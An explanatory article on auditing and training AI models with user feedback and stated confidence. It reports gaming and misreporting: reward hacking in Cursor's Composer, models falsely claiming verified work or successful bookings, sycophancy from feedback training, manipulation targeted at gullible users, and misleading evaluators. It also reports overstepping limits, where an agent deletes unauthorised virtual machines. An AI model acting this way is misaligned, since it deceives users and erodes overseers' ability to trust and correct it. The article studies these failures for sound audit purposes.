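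A labeller that missed many complaints could widen the gap, though the manual check found no sign of this. Chance can't explain the gap, because 30 out of 34 is too far from 30%. The two teams may have differed in what they counted as a new request and what they counted as a request to continue or improve the last answer. If someone asks for a story and then asks for a version with a happier ending, one reader might interpret the second request as dissatisfaction and another as a new task.

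The selection method matters more for the LMSYS conversations. Liu and colleagues reused only conversations in which the 2024 study had already marked some feedback. In those conversations, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, but a company can't use that figure to estimate how often its own users will complain.

Researchers interpret follow-up questions differently. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of a user who wasn't fully satisfied. When Peng and colleagues built their full dataset, they treated relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement", because a user who asks more about an answer may be interested in it. "How much oil does that include?" could count as a complaint about the calorie estimate in one study and as approval of it in the other.

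They also reclassified a neutral message as positive if it was within two turns of a message with positive feedback on a similar topic. This added 12,310 positive examples, and in a check of 20 cases the assumption held for 90%. In the final dataset, roughly three in ten of the 186,000 examples were positive, compared with one in 18 of the messages with feedback in the original sample. The procedure may be good enough for collecting examples of satisfying answers, but it is a poor way to measure errors because a user who is pleased with a conversation may not have noticed a false answer in it.

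### Praise for bad answers and complaints about good ones

Liu and colleagues also compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones, using 1,000 of each from both collections. An automatic scoring tool rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise a model for answering an improper request. In the LMSYS conversations, many of these users were trying to get the model to ignore its safety rules and used praise to encourage it.

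In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to difficult, specific questions. "Great job!" is therefore better evidence of a good answer in WildChat than in LMSYS. Even in WildChat, praise reflects only what the user can judge, so someone who didn't know the calorie count of fried rice might thank the chatbot for a wrong one.

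Peng and colleagues noticed the opposite problem, in which users complained after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. A further check with gpt-oss-120b found about 572 such complaints, a tiny share of the dataset. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Unjustified complaints about refusals would therefore barely change an overall complaint rate. It still makes sense to leave refusals out of an audit of stated confidence, because "I can't help with that" contains no factual answer to check.

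Complaints that add something to the original request are a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues used a scoring model to compare answers that users in the LMSYS data had complained about with the same chatbots' next attempts. The model scored the second answer higher 58% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 25% of the time when it was given only the original request.

Many users may have wanted something they hadn't asked for at first. Or the second answer may have looked incomplete because it often contained only the missing piece, such as the rest of a list. In either case, the first answer could have been correct for the question as written. If the chatbot had given that answer 90% confidence, counting the complaint as an error would make it seem overconfident when it had only failed to guess what the user wanted.

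### Chats that end without a reaction

These methods can't label the last answer in a conversation, because no user message follows it. A conversation with only one answer therefore yields no labels. If 600 of 1,000 conversations have one answer and the other 400 have three, 1,000 of the 1,800 answers in the log can't be labeled.

As with good abandonment in search, a chat that ends may mean success, failure or an interruption. The answers that do have follow-ups are therefore a biased sample, and the direction of the bias depends on why people leave. Here are two invented chatbots, each of which gave 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones:

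| | Share of right answers that end the chat | Share of wrong answers that end the chat | Error rate of answers with a follow-up | Error rate of last answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users leave when satisfied | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| Users leave when frustrated | 50% | 70% | 13% | 26% |

Both chatbots are wrong 20% of the time, but an auditor who knew exactly which of the answers with follow-ups were wrong would still conclude that one chatbot was almost three times as error-prone as the other.

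Asking people at the end whether they were satisfied would help separate success from frustration, but it wouldn't show whether the answer was right. A person who believes a false answer leaves satisfied and may learn the truth days later or never. For example, someone given bad visa advice may discover the mistake at the airport, long after the log has recorded a short and apparently successful chat.

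Labelling users' follow-up messages can't detect an error in the last answer of a conversation, because no message follows it. The problem is worse if confident answers discourage further questions. Suppose a user asks whether a mushroom is edible. If the model answers "I'm 50% sure", the user may ask again, perhaps with a better photograph, but if it answers "I'm 95% sure", the user may end the conversation. Wrong answers given with high confidence would then be especially likely to come last and go undetected. An audit needs to measure user satisfaction and correctness separately for a random sample of final answers, and an expert has to judge correctness.

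A user's later behaviour can supply some of the missing information. If a user asks the same question again the next day, the first answer probably didn't resolve it. Looking for repeated questions works only if the log links a user's conversations, and it misses anyone who takes the question to another chatbot or a friend.

### Re-running conversations that users flagged

OpenAI also uses complaints to test newer models. It collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and has newer models answer the same prompts. When it launched GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims on such prompts were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

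The second improvement is smaller because a response counts as wrong if even one claim in it is false. Suppose each response makes ten claims and errors occur independently. If the share of false claims falls by a third, from 15% to 10%, the share of responses with at least one error falls by only 19%, from 80% to 65%. Those starting figures are invented, and the real ones can't be worked out from OpenAI's percentages, because a 33% reduction could be from 60% to 40% or from 3% to 2%.

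The improvement also depends on the questions. OpenAI's figures, reported in The Verge (Peters, 2026), cover GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model in ChatGPT. It made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer on conversations that users had flagged.

OpenAI now includes this test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The test measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

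OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was greatest when the models had little time to reason. OpenAI presents the result in words and a chart, but doesn't give the number of conversations in the test or identify the earlier models that produced the errors. Two OpenAI cards from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, have a section with the same heading.

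The settings used in such tests matter too. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's launch post that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

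OpenAI warns that the error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the test consists of cases especially likely to produce errors. OpenAI therefore can't use this test to estimate how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

Comparing two models on the same conversations avoids that problem, but the comparison can still be unfair if one of them produced the flagged errors. For example, an old and a new model might each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. If users flag a representative 30 of the old model's errors, and the old model repeats them all when OpenAI runs it again, it would get all 30 wrong, while the new model would get about 12 wrong. The new model would appear to make 60% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate.

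OpenAI acknowledges this kind of bias elsewhere in the Astra card, where it explains that two earlier models did worse on a set of attacks because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models. A fairer comparison would use errors from a third model older than both, though a model that resembled the third might still share more of its mistakes.

Users also have to notice an error before they can flag it, so the test contains mistakes like the wrong year for a famous match more often than mistakes only a specialist would recognise. A new model that made fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones could do better on the test without being more accurate.

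### Flagged errors and calibration

None of the published results on flagged conversations includes stated confidence. OpenAI could ask the model for it, but the answers wouldn't show whether the model was calibrated in normal use, because flagged questions may be harder than usual. Suppose a model says "90% sure" on 800 easy questions, of which it gets 97.5% right, and on 200 hard ones, of which it gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, since it gets 90% of the 1,000 questions right. But if 50 of them are flagged and 45 of those are hard, it will get only about 64% of the flagged questions right and seem badly overconfident.

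A flagged set could still help to test discrimination. Earlier models got these questions wrong, so many of them should be harder than average for a new model too. If the new model is wrong more often on them than on random questions but states the same average confidence for both, its confidence doesn't reflect the difference in difficulty. Experts would also need to check a random sample, since the flagged set can't provide the new model's normal error rate.

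OpenAI's deployment simulations come closer to measuring overconfidence in ordinary use. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol continue real ChatGPT conversations from the point where GPT-5.5 had replied. Another model, which could read the reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol wrote before each reply, checked for several kinds of bad behaviour, including "concealed uncertainty". GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5.

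This is weak evidence of an improvement. OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and didn't adjust for making several comparisons. In its simulation of GPT-5.5, the rates of behaviours differed from those in the model's real conversations by a median factor of 1.5. But because the conversations weren't chosen for complaints, the method can find cases where the model gave a firm answer despite doubts in its hidden reasoning, which users couldn't see and so couldn't object to.

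### Interrupting, approving and undoing an agent's work

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, for example by running commands or editing files, so their logs contain more kinds of user reactions than chat logs do. A user can approve or reject an action beforehand, interrupt the agent while it works, or undo a change afterwards.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes a session in which a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and began to clean them up. It stopped when the user objected, but by then some unsaved work may have been lost. A log that counted only approvals before an action would not show this error, because the user objected after the clean-up had begun.

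Agents also express confidence by reporting that they have checked something. In another session, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. It found the problem in its script only after someone challenged it. A claim like "all tests pass" can reassure users as much as "95% sure", and may well lead them not to check the work.

OpenAI tested the honesty of models' final reports on coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's. Sol's users would have had more errors to find but also more false reassurance that there were none, so they could have corrected the model either more often or less often than Astra's users.

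How often an agent asks for approval depends on the product's rules as well as the agent's judgement. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy on when to ask for permission, such as before certain purchases. In deliberately difficult tests of office work, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A company that introduced such a policy would see many more approval requests in its logs, and the share that users rejected could change even if the agent proposed the same purchases.

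Users don't make all of these decisions, either. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review feature that uses a second model to assess certain commands and block those it classifies as unsafe. If that model removes the worst proposals before a person sees them, a high human approval rate is partly due to this filtering.

Experience can change how people supervise an agent. Suppose a newcomer reviews 200 commands one at a time and rejects six. A few months later, the same person lets the agent run 200 commands without asking and interrupts it four times. The rejection rate has fallen from 3% to zero and interruptions have risen from zero to four, but the agent may be as reliable as before. An auditor should compare users who work in the same approval mode, and count rejections, interruptions and reversals together.

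An interruption or an undone change doesn't necessarily mean the agent was wrong, because users also change their minds, as some did in SWE-chat. Undoing a change at least suggests that the user looked at the result, whereas a user who approves 40 commands in a row may have stopped reading them.

Companies can measure some of what users miss, because they use AI models to monitor agents. OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning and rates the severity of any misbehaviour. Most of what it finds is minor, such as overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. An auditor could check how often users objected in the sessions with these problems. This would give a rough estimate of how often users notice overconfidence, though only for the cases that the monitor caught.

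### Who holds the logs

The companies that run chatbots and agents hold nearly all of this information. OpenAI, for example, has the flagged conversations, the users' later messages and the models' hidden reasoning, and it decides which results to publish. An outsider who reads that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors on flagged conversations can't check how OpenAI chose the conversations or see how another company's model does on them.

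Outsiders can study public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Liu and colleagues also released their data and code, as did Peng and colleagues. But the people in the public collections aren't typical users. Chatbot Arena visitors come to evaluate models and may ask questions whose answers they already know, which would make them unusually good at catching errors. WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, so people with private medical or legal questions may have stayed away.

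The models in the public collections are also old. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite weaker models' answers in their experiments, and they give the lack of logs from newer models as one reason. A researcher can ask a current model the questions in WildChat and record its stated confidence, but the complaints in the log are about a different model's answers. The researcher would still have to show users the current model's stated confidence to find out how they react to it.

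Researchers could adapt WildChat's arrangement for that purpose by offering free access to a current model that states its confidence with every answer, hiding the figure from a random half of the users, and having experts check some of the answers. The difficulty would be persuading people who already have a chatbot on their phone to use this one for things they care about.

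## What happens when models are trained on user reactions

Companies use their logs to improve models as well as to judge them. Suppose the maker of the food diary trains its model to produce entries that users leave alone. Users' reactions to each version then shape the next. The correction rate is no longer independent evidence about the model, because the company has trained the model to lower it.

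Training can lower the correction rate in several ways. Say 20% of entries are wrong, users correct half of these, and they never change right entries, so they correct 10% of all entries. After training, they correct 6%:

| What changed | Error rate | Detection rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The model makes fewer errors | 12% | 50% | 6% |
| Its errors are harder to notice | 20% | 30% | 6% |
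| It makes more errors, but they are much harder to notice | 24% | 25% | 6% |

Training that counts only corrections treats the last three outcomes as equally good. The model could make errors harder to notice by writing "rice dish with meat" instead of "chicken fried rice", or by stating higher confidence, which leads fewer people to check. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training makes whatever wording gets fewer corrections more common.

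Using the log to test a replacement model also favours the old model that produced it. With the starting figures above, and assuming that every correction is right, the log shows the true food for 90% of entries, because the old model got 80% right and users fixed another 10%. The other 10% are mistakes that nobody noticed. A perfect replacement would therefore match the log on 90% of entries, and so would the old model, since users left 90% of its entries unchanged. If users caught only 30% of errors, the perfect model would score 86% and the old one 94%.

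### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop for recommender systems in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items appeared at every step. Users chose one item per step. They had a good idea of what they would like but also favoured items near the top of the list.

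Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and one that knew every user's true preferences. In one version of the simulation, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and observed users for 50 more. In the other, they began training after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90, using all the choices recorded so far.

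They then measured the overlap between similar users' choices by dividing the number of items both users had chosen by the number either had chosen. For example, if two users each chose ten items and five were the same, their overlap is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. With repeated training, it kept rising for every recommender except the random one, but users didn't get correspondingly more value from their choices. Those who got the least value generally had the most overlap with the user most similar to them.

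The simulated users' preferences never changed, so they came to behave more alike only because of what the recommenders showed them. A company that treated the log as a record of their preferences would have concluded that they wanted the same things.

Something similar could happen with swaps in the food diary. If the app offers chicken, beef and pork as alternatives, a user who ate duck may pick chicken because it is close enough. The next model learns that duck looks like chicken and becomes less likely to offer duck. Chaney and colleagues recommend that when companies record what users did, they at least also record which system was running. For the diary, that would mean storing the model version, the stated confidence and the list of alternatives with every entry.

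### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards, which are scores for the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

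Cursor reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which some users got the improved version and others didn't. The improved version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its response time was 10.3% lower. A more accurate model would produce results like these, but faster replies alone might have prevented some of the complaints. Cursor gives no starting rates or margins of error. If the change is relative and 10% of replies drew a dissatisfied follow-up before, about 9.7% would now.

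Training on live reactions also went wrong in two ways that would have misled an auditor. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

A made-up example shows why training would favour this. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a discarded example scores 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call is better because it is discarded and scores 0. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

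Discarding the examples also removed the failures from the training record. If an auditor had used that record to compare confidence levels, low-confidence tasks would probably have lost the most failures and looked more reliable than they were. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward made asking advantageous no matter how often Composer did it.

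This would have made the surviving edits look better. Imagine 100 tasks, 70 of them easy and 30 risky, where users keep 95% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones:

| | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer edits on every task | 100 | 81.5 | 81.5% |
| Composer asks a question on 20 risky tasks | 80 | 71.5 | 89.4% |

The share of edits that users keep rises by about eight points while the model completes less work. Cursor found through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits. An auditor should track both how often a model gives an answer that users could correct and how often they correct it.

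Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of gaming easier to catch, although it also gives the model more opportunities for it. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempt becomes "a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve the training. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

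That argument is convincing for failures that get in users' way. A programmer soon notices when an agent keeps asking questions and never edits anything. But a programmer who doesn't notice a subtle bug can't report it, and Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for many bugs to appear. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which an auditor would need to test.

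The speed of the cycle creates another difficulty. At one release every five hours, a month's log could contain reactions to 144 versions of the model. By the time experts finished a week-long review of one version, the company would have replaced it many times.

### Emoji reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, along with scores for helpfulness and safety.

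The reward model was very good at its job. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions from real users. But Han and colleagues found that it seemed poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They tried giving it different weights and tested the resulting chatbots on live users:

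| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and training taught the chatbot to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes did so turn after turn, even when the user had only typed gibberish. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase in hearts amounted to about 28 more per 100,000 replies, but the training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone.

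Both trained versions of Meta's chatbot also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline, because users rewarded replies that ended the conversation. Composer had learned to ask more questions, because its reward penalised bad edits. Either change would affect an audit. A chatbot that closes the conversation gets fewer follow-up messages in which users might complain, so its complaint rate could fall even if its answers didn't improve.

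A later Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), used user reactions more cautiously while developing 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that models trained to predict users' reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards. For instance, users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the useful clarifying question before it, which favoured long answers over questions. The team used these predictions only as additional scores when choosing which replies to include in the training data.

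Predicting several reactions at once may make gaming easier to spot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) does this with behaviours measured over several lengths of time. If hearts increased but fewer people came back the next week, a company would have reason to check how the chatbot was getting the hearts. But users who believed a false answer might still leave a heart and come back.

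### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

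The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this probably amplified the problem. Changes to how the model used memory and newer data may also have contributed. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

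OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day.

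OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the update had trained the model on one of the signals the company used to decide whether the training had worked. Random assignment can show that a new model causes users to give more thumbs-up ratings, but not that its answers are better.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that this increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-reward replies. For example, a user's question might contain a false assumption that 10% of the model's possible replies go along with. If 25% of the highest-scoring replies go along with it, training towards high scores will make agreement more common, even though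 most of the highest-scoring replies still correct the user.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a related remedy called hindsight simulation, in which people give feedback after seeing simulated consequences of the model's advice. Waiting to collect feedback should help when the consequences reveal the mistake, as they would for someone who followed bad directions. It would help less in the food diary, where a user might log the wrong number of calories for a year without finding out.

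OpenAI also said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

### Approval without correctness

Neither Meta nor OpenAI measured whether training on reactions made users worse at catching errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming problems. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once using a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once using a reward model trained on people's judgements of answers to this type of question. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two easiest tests for the problem, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

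Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers.

| Training reward | Increase in outputs that evaluators approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
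|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. Evaluators reported that the models' arguments used invented statistics and well-chosen quotations. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

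Results like these would make a correction log misleading. Under the general reward, the detection rate fell from 53% to 30%. If 40% of a model's answers were wrong both before and after training, and users changed only wrong answers, the correction rate would drop from 21% to 12%, and the company would appear to have removed almost half of the errors.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own evidence partial in the full critique, but consider the bugs alone enough to threaten the conclusions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does, though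 they still illustrate how approval could diverge from accuracy.

Carroll did not object to the general idea that models can learn to game feedback, since he also helped lead the best-known experiment on models gaming user feedback. According to a version of the critique on LessWrong, feedback from paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses, differs in important ways from user feedback.

### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

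In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the situations.

In one situation, simulated users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model began telling users that the booking had succeeded, and a user who believed this would have no reason to correct it.

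The most worrying result for an audit came from simulated conversations about personal problems such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would give a thumbs-up for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that these users were gullible, but the researchers report that the effect didn't depend on those hints.

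When a model targets only 2% of users, a random sample of 700 conversations would include about 14 with those users, so an auditor could easily mistake a pattern of manipulation for a few isolated errors. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the pattern either, because the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores were no different from before training. Williams and colleagues found it by giving the model nearly identical conversations that differed only in the user's character. An auditor could test stated confidence the same way, for instance by checking whether the model sounds surer about the same wrong answer when the user seems trusting.

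When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the booking task's training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, some of whom behaved unrealistically, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it does so in real products.

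### Keeping training data separate from audit data

If the maker of the food diary wants to use corrections to both train and evaluate the model, it should set aside some users at random and never train on their reactions. If it split the data by entry instead, the model could learn that one person always changes "prawns" to "shrimp", and then seem more accurate on that person's remaining entries.

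The company also has to avoid using the held-back reactions to choose between models. Suppose it has 20 equally good versions and measures each one's correction rate with a standard error of one percentage point. On average, the version with the lowest measured rate will look almost 1.9 points better than it is. If the company releases that version, it needs new data to estimate its true rate. A company that picks a new version every five hours would quickly use up its held-back data.

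Keeping some users' reactions out of training doesn't protect against mistakes that all users miss. If the model learned that it could leave out the oil, the correction rate would fall both for those users and for the users whose reactions it was trained on.

Nie and colleagues ran into a version of this problem even though they kept test conversations separate from training ones. They judged replies with the same reward models that had guided the training. On conversations from real users, these models scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. But when users tried the new version in an A/B test, a measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The A/B test caught the problem because it didn't rely on the reward models' scores, though engagement is no better than a heart reaction as a measure of truth.

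The company could therefore also keep one type of reaction out of training. It might train on immediate swaps and use later changes only for measurement, such as when someone logs the same lunch again a week later and fixes the recipe. This would catch a model that had learned to produce entries that look right at a quick glance. But both signals come from the same people, who may never learn about the oil, so an audit also needs experts to check random entries.

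Those experts need evidence that the model's output can't influence. A dietitian who sees only the photo and a persuasive entry might miss the same things as the user, so some of the checks should use weighed meals. In the booking example, the expert would check whether the airline has the reservation. The company should also keep the checked entries out of training, or draw new ones for each audit, because a model that has trained on the answers will do better on those entries than on others.

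The company also needs to remeasure the detection rate after each significant round of training. Otherwise, if errors become harder to notice, it could wrongly conclude that there are fewer of them. Experts can't keep up with releases every few hours, but the company could keep a random group of users on one version for a month and have experts check that group's entries.

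## Whether corrections can train honest confidence

A company could train only the confidence that a model states with its answers, instead of rewarding the model for answers that users leave alone. The goal would be honest confidence, meaning only that the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. A single diary entry is either right or wrong, so this chance is the share of correct entries among all those that look alike to the model. If seven in ten photographs that look alike to the model show chicken fried rice, the honest confidence for that answer is 70%.

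Researchers can now train models to state confidence much closer to their accuracy, but the methods require data on which answers were right. With users' corrections in place of that data, the same methods can train a model that is right 70% of the time to state 95% confidence.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

When an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence p, the average Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 when the model states 70% and 0.25 when it states 50% or 90%.

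Some rewards that sound just as sensible don't have this property. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model that stated confidence p a reward of p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. If the answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is p(2q − 1). This is highest when the model states 100% for any answer more likely right than wrong, and 0% for any answer more likely wrong. Their training still lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 35%. The model evidently hadn't reached the extremes the reward favours, but longer training might have taken it there.

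### Training with an answer key

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score to a model's confidence figure just before the model prints it. At that point the model assigns a probability to every figure from 0 to 100, and ConfTuner averages the penalties for those figures, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to print 50% or 90%, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.53. Li and colleagues prove that the average penalty is lowest when the model always prints the figure closest to its true chance of being right. Training needs only a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, not the true chance itself, and 2,000 marked questions were enough.

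Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answers and the confidence together. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier penalty from this reward. They compared the result with the same model trained for correctness alone, whereas Li and colleagues compared their models with the untrained versions:

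| Training and test | ECE without it | ECE with it | AUROC without it | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Calibration reward, multi-step questions | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration reward, six unfamiliar question sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

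(Each ConfTuner row averages five question sets, only one of which resembled the training questions.)

Calibration and discrimination both improved in every row of the table, and remapping the confidence figures afterwards can't improve discrimination. Accuracy on the multi-step questions was only slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. But the calibration error was seven times as large on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. The maker of a food diary would therefore need marked entries from its own product, since a model trained on trivia might still be badly calibrated on meals.

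### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Damani and colleagues kept the reward for correctness because a model that knows nothing can earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Their combined reward doesn't favor giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which always scores zero. A model that honestly states its chance q of being right scores q − q(1 − q) = q² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average is q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is between 0 and 50%. The deliberately wrong answer then scores better than an honest attempt at a hard question.

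*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in a small Qwen model. With the Brier penalty alone, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. With the double penalty, the damage varied. On questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest third or so of cases and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Accuracy barely changed on one set of mathematics problems, but on another the model stopped giving right answers. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The single penalty did not cause accuracy to collapse in this way.

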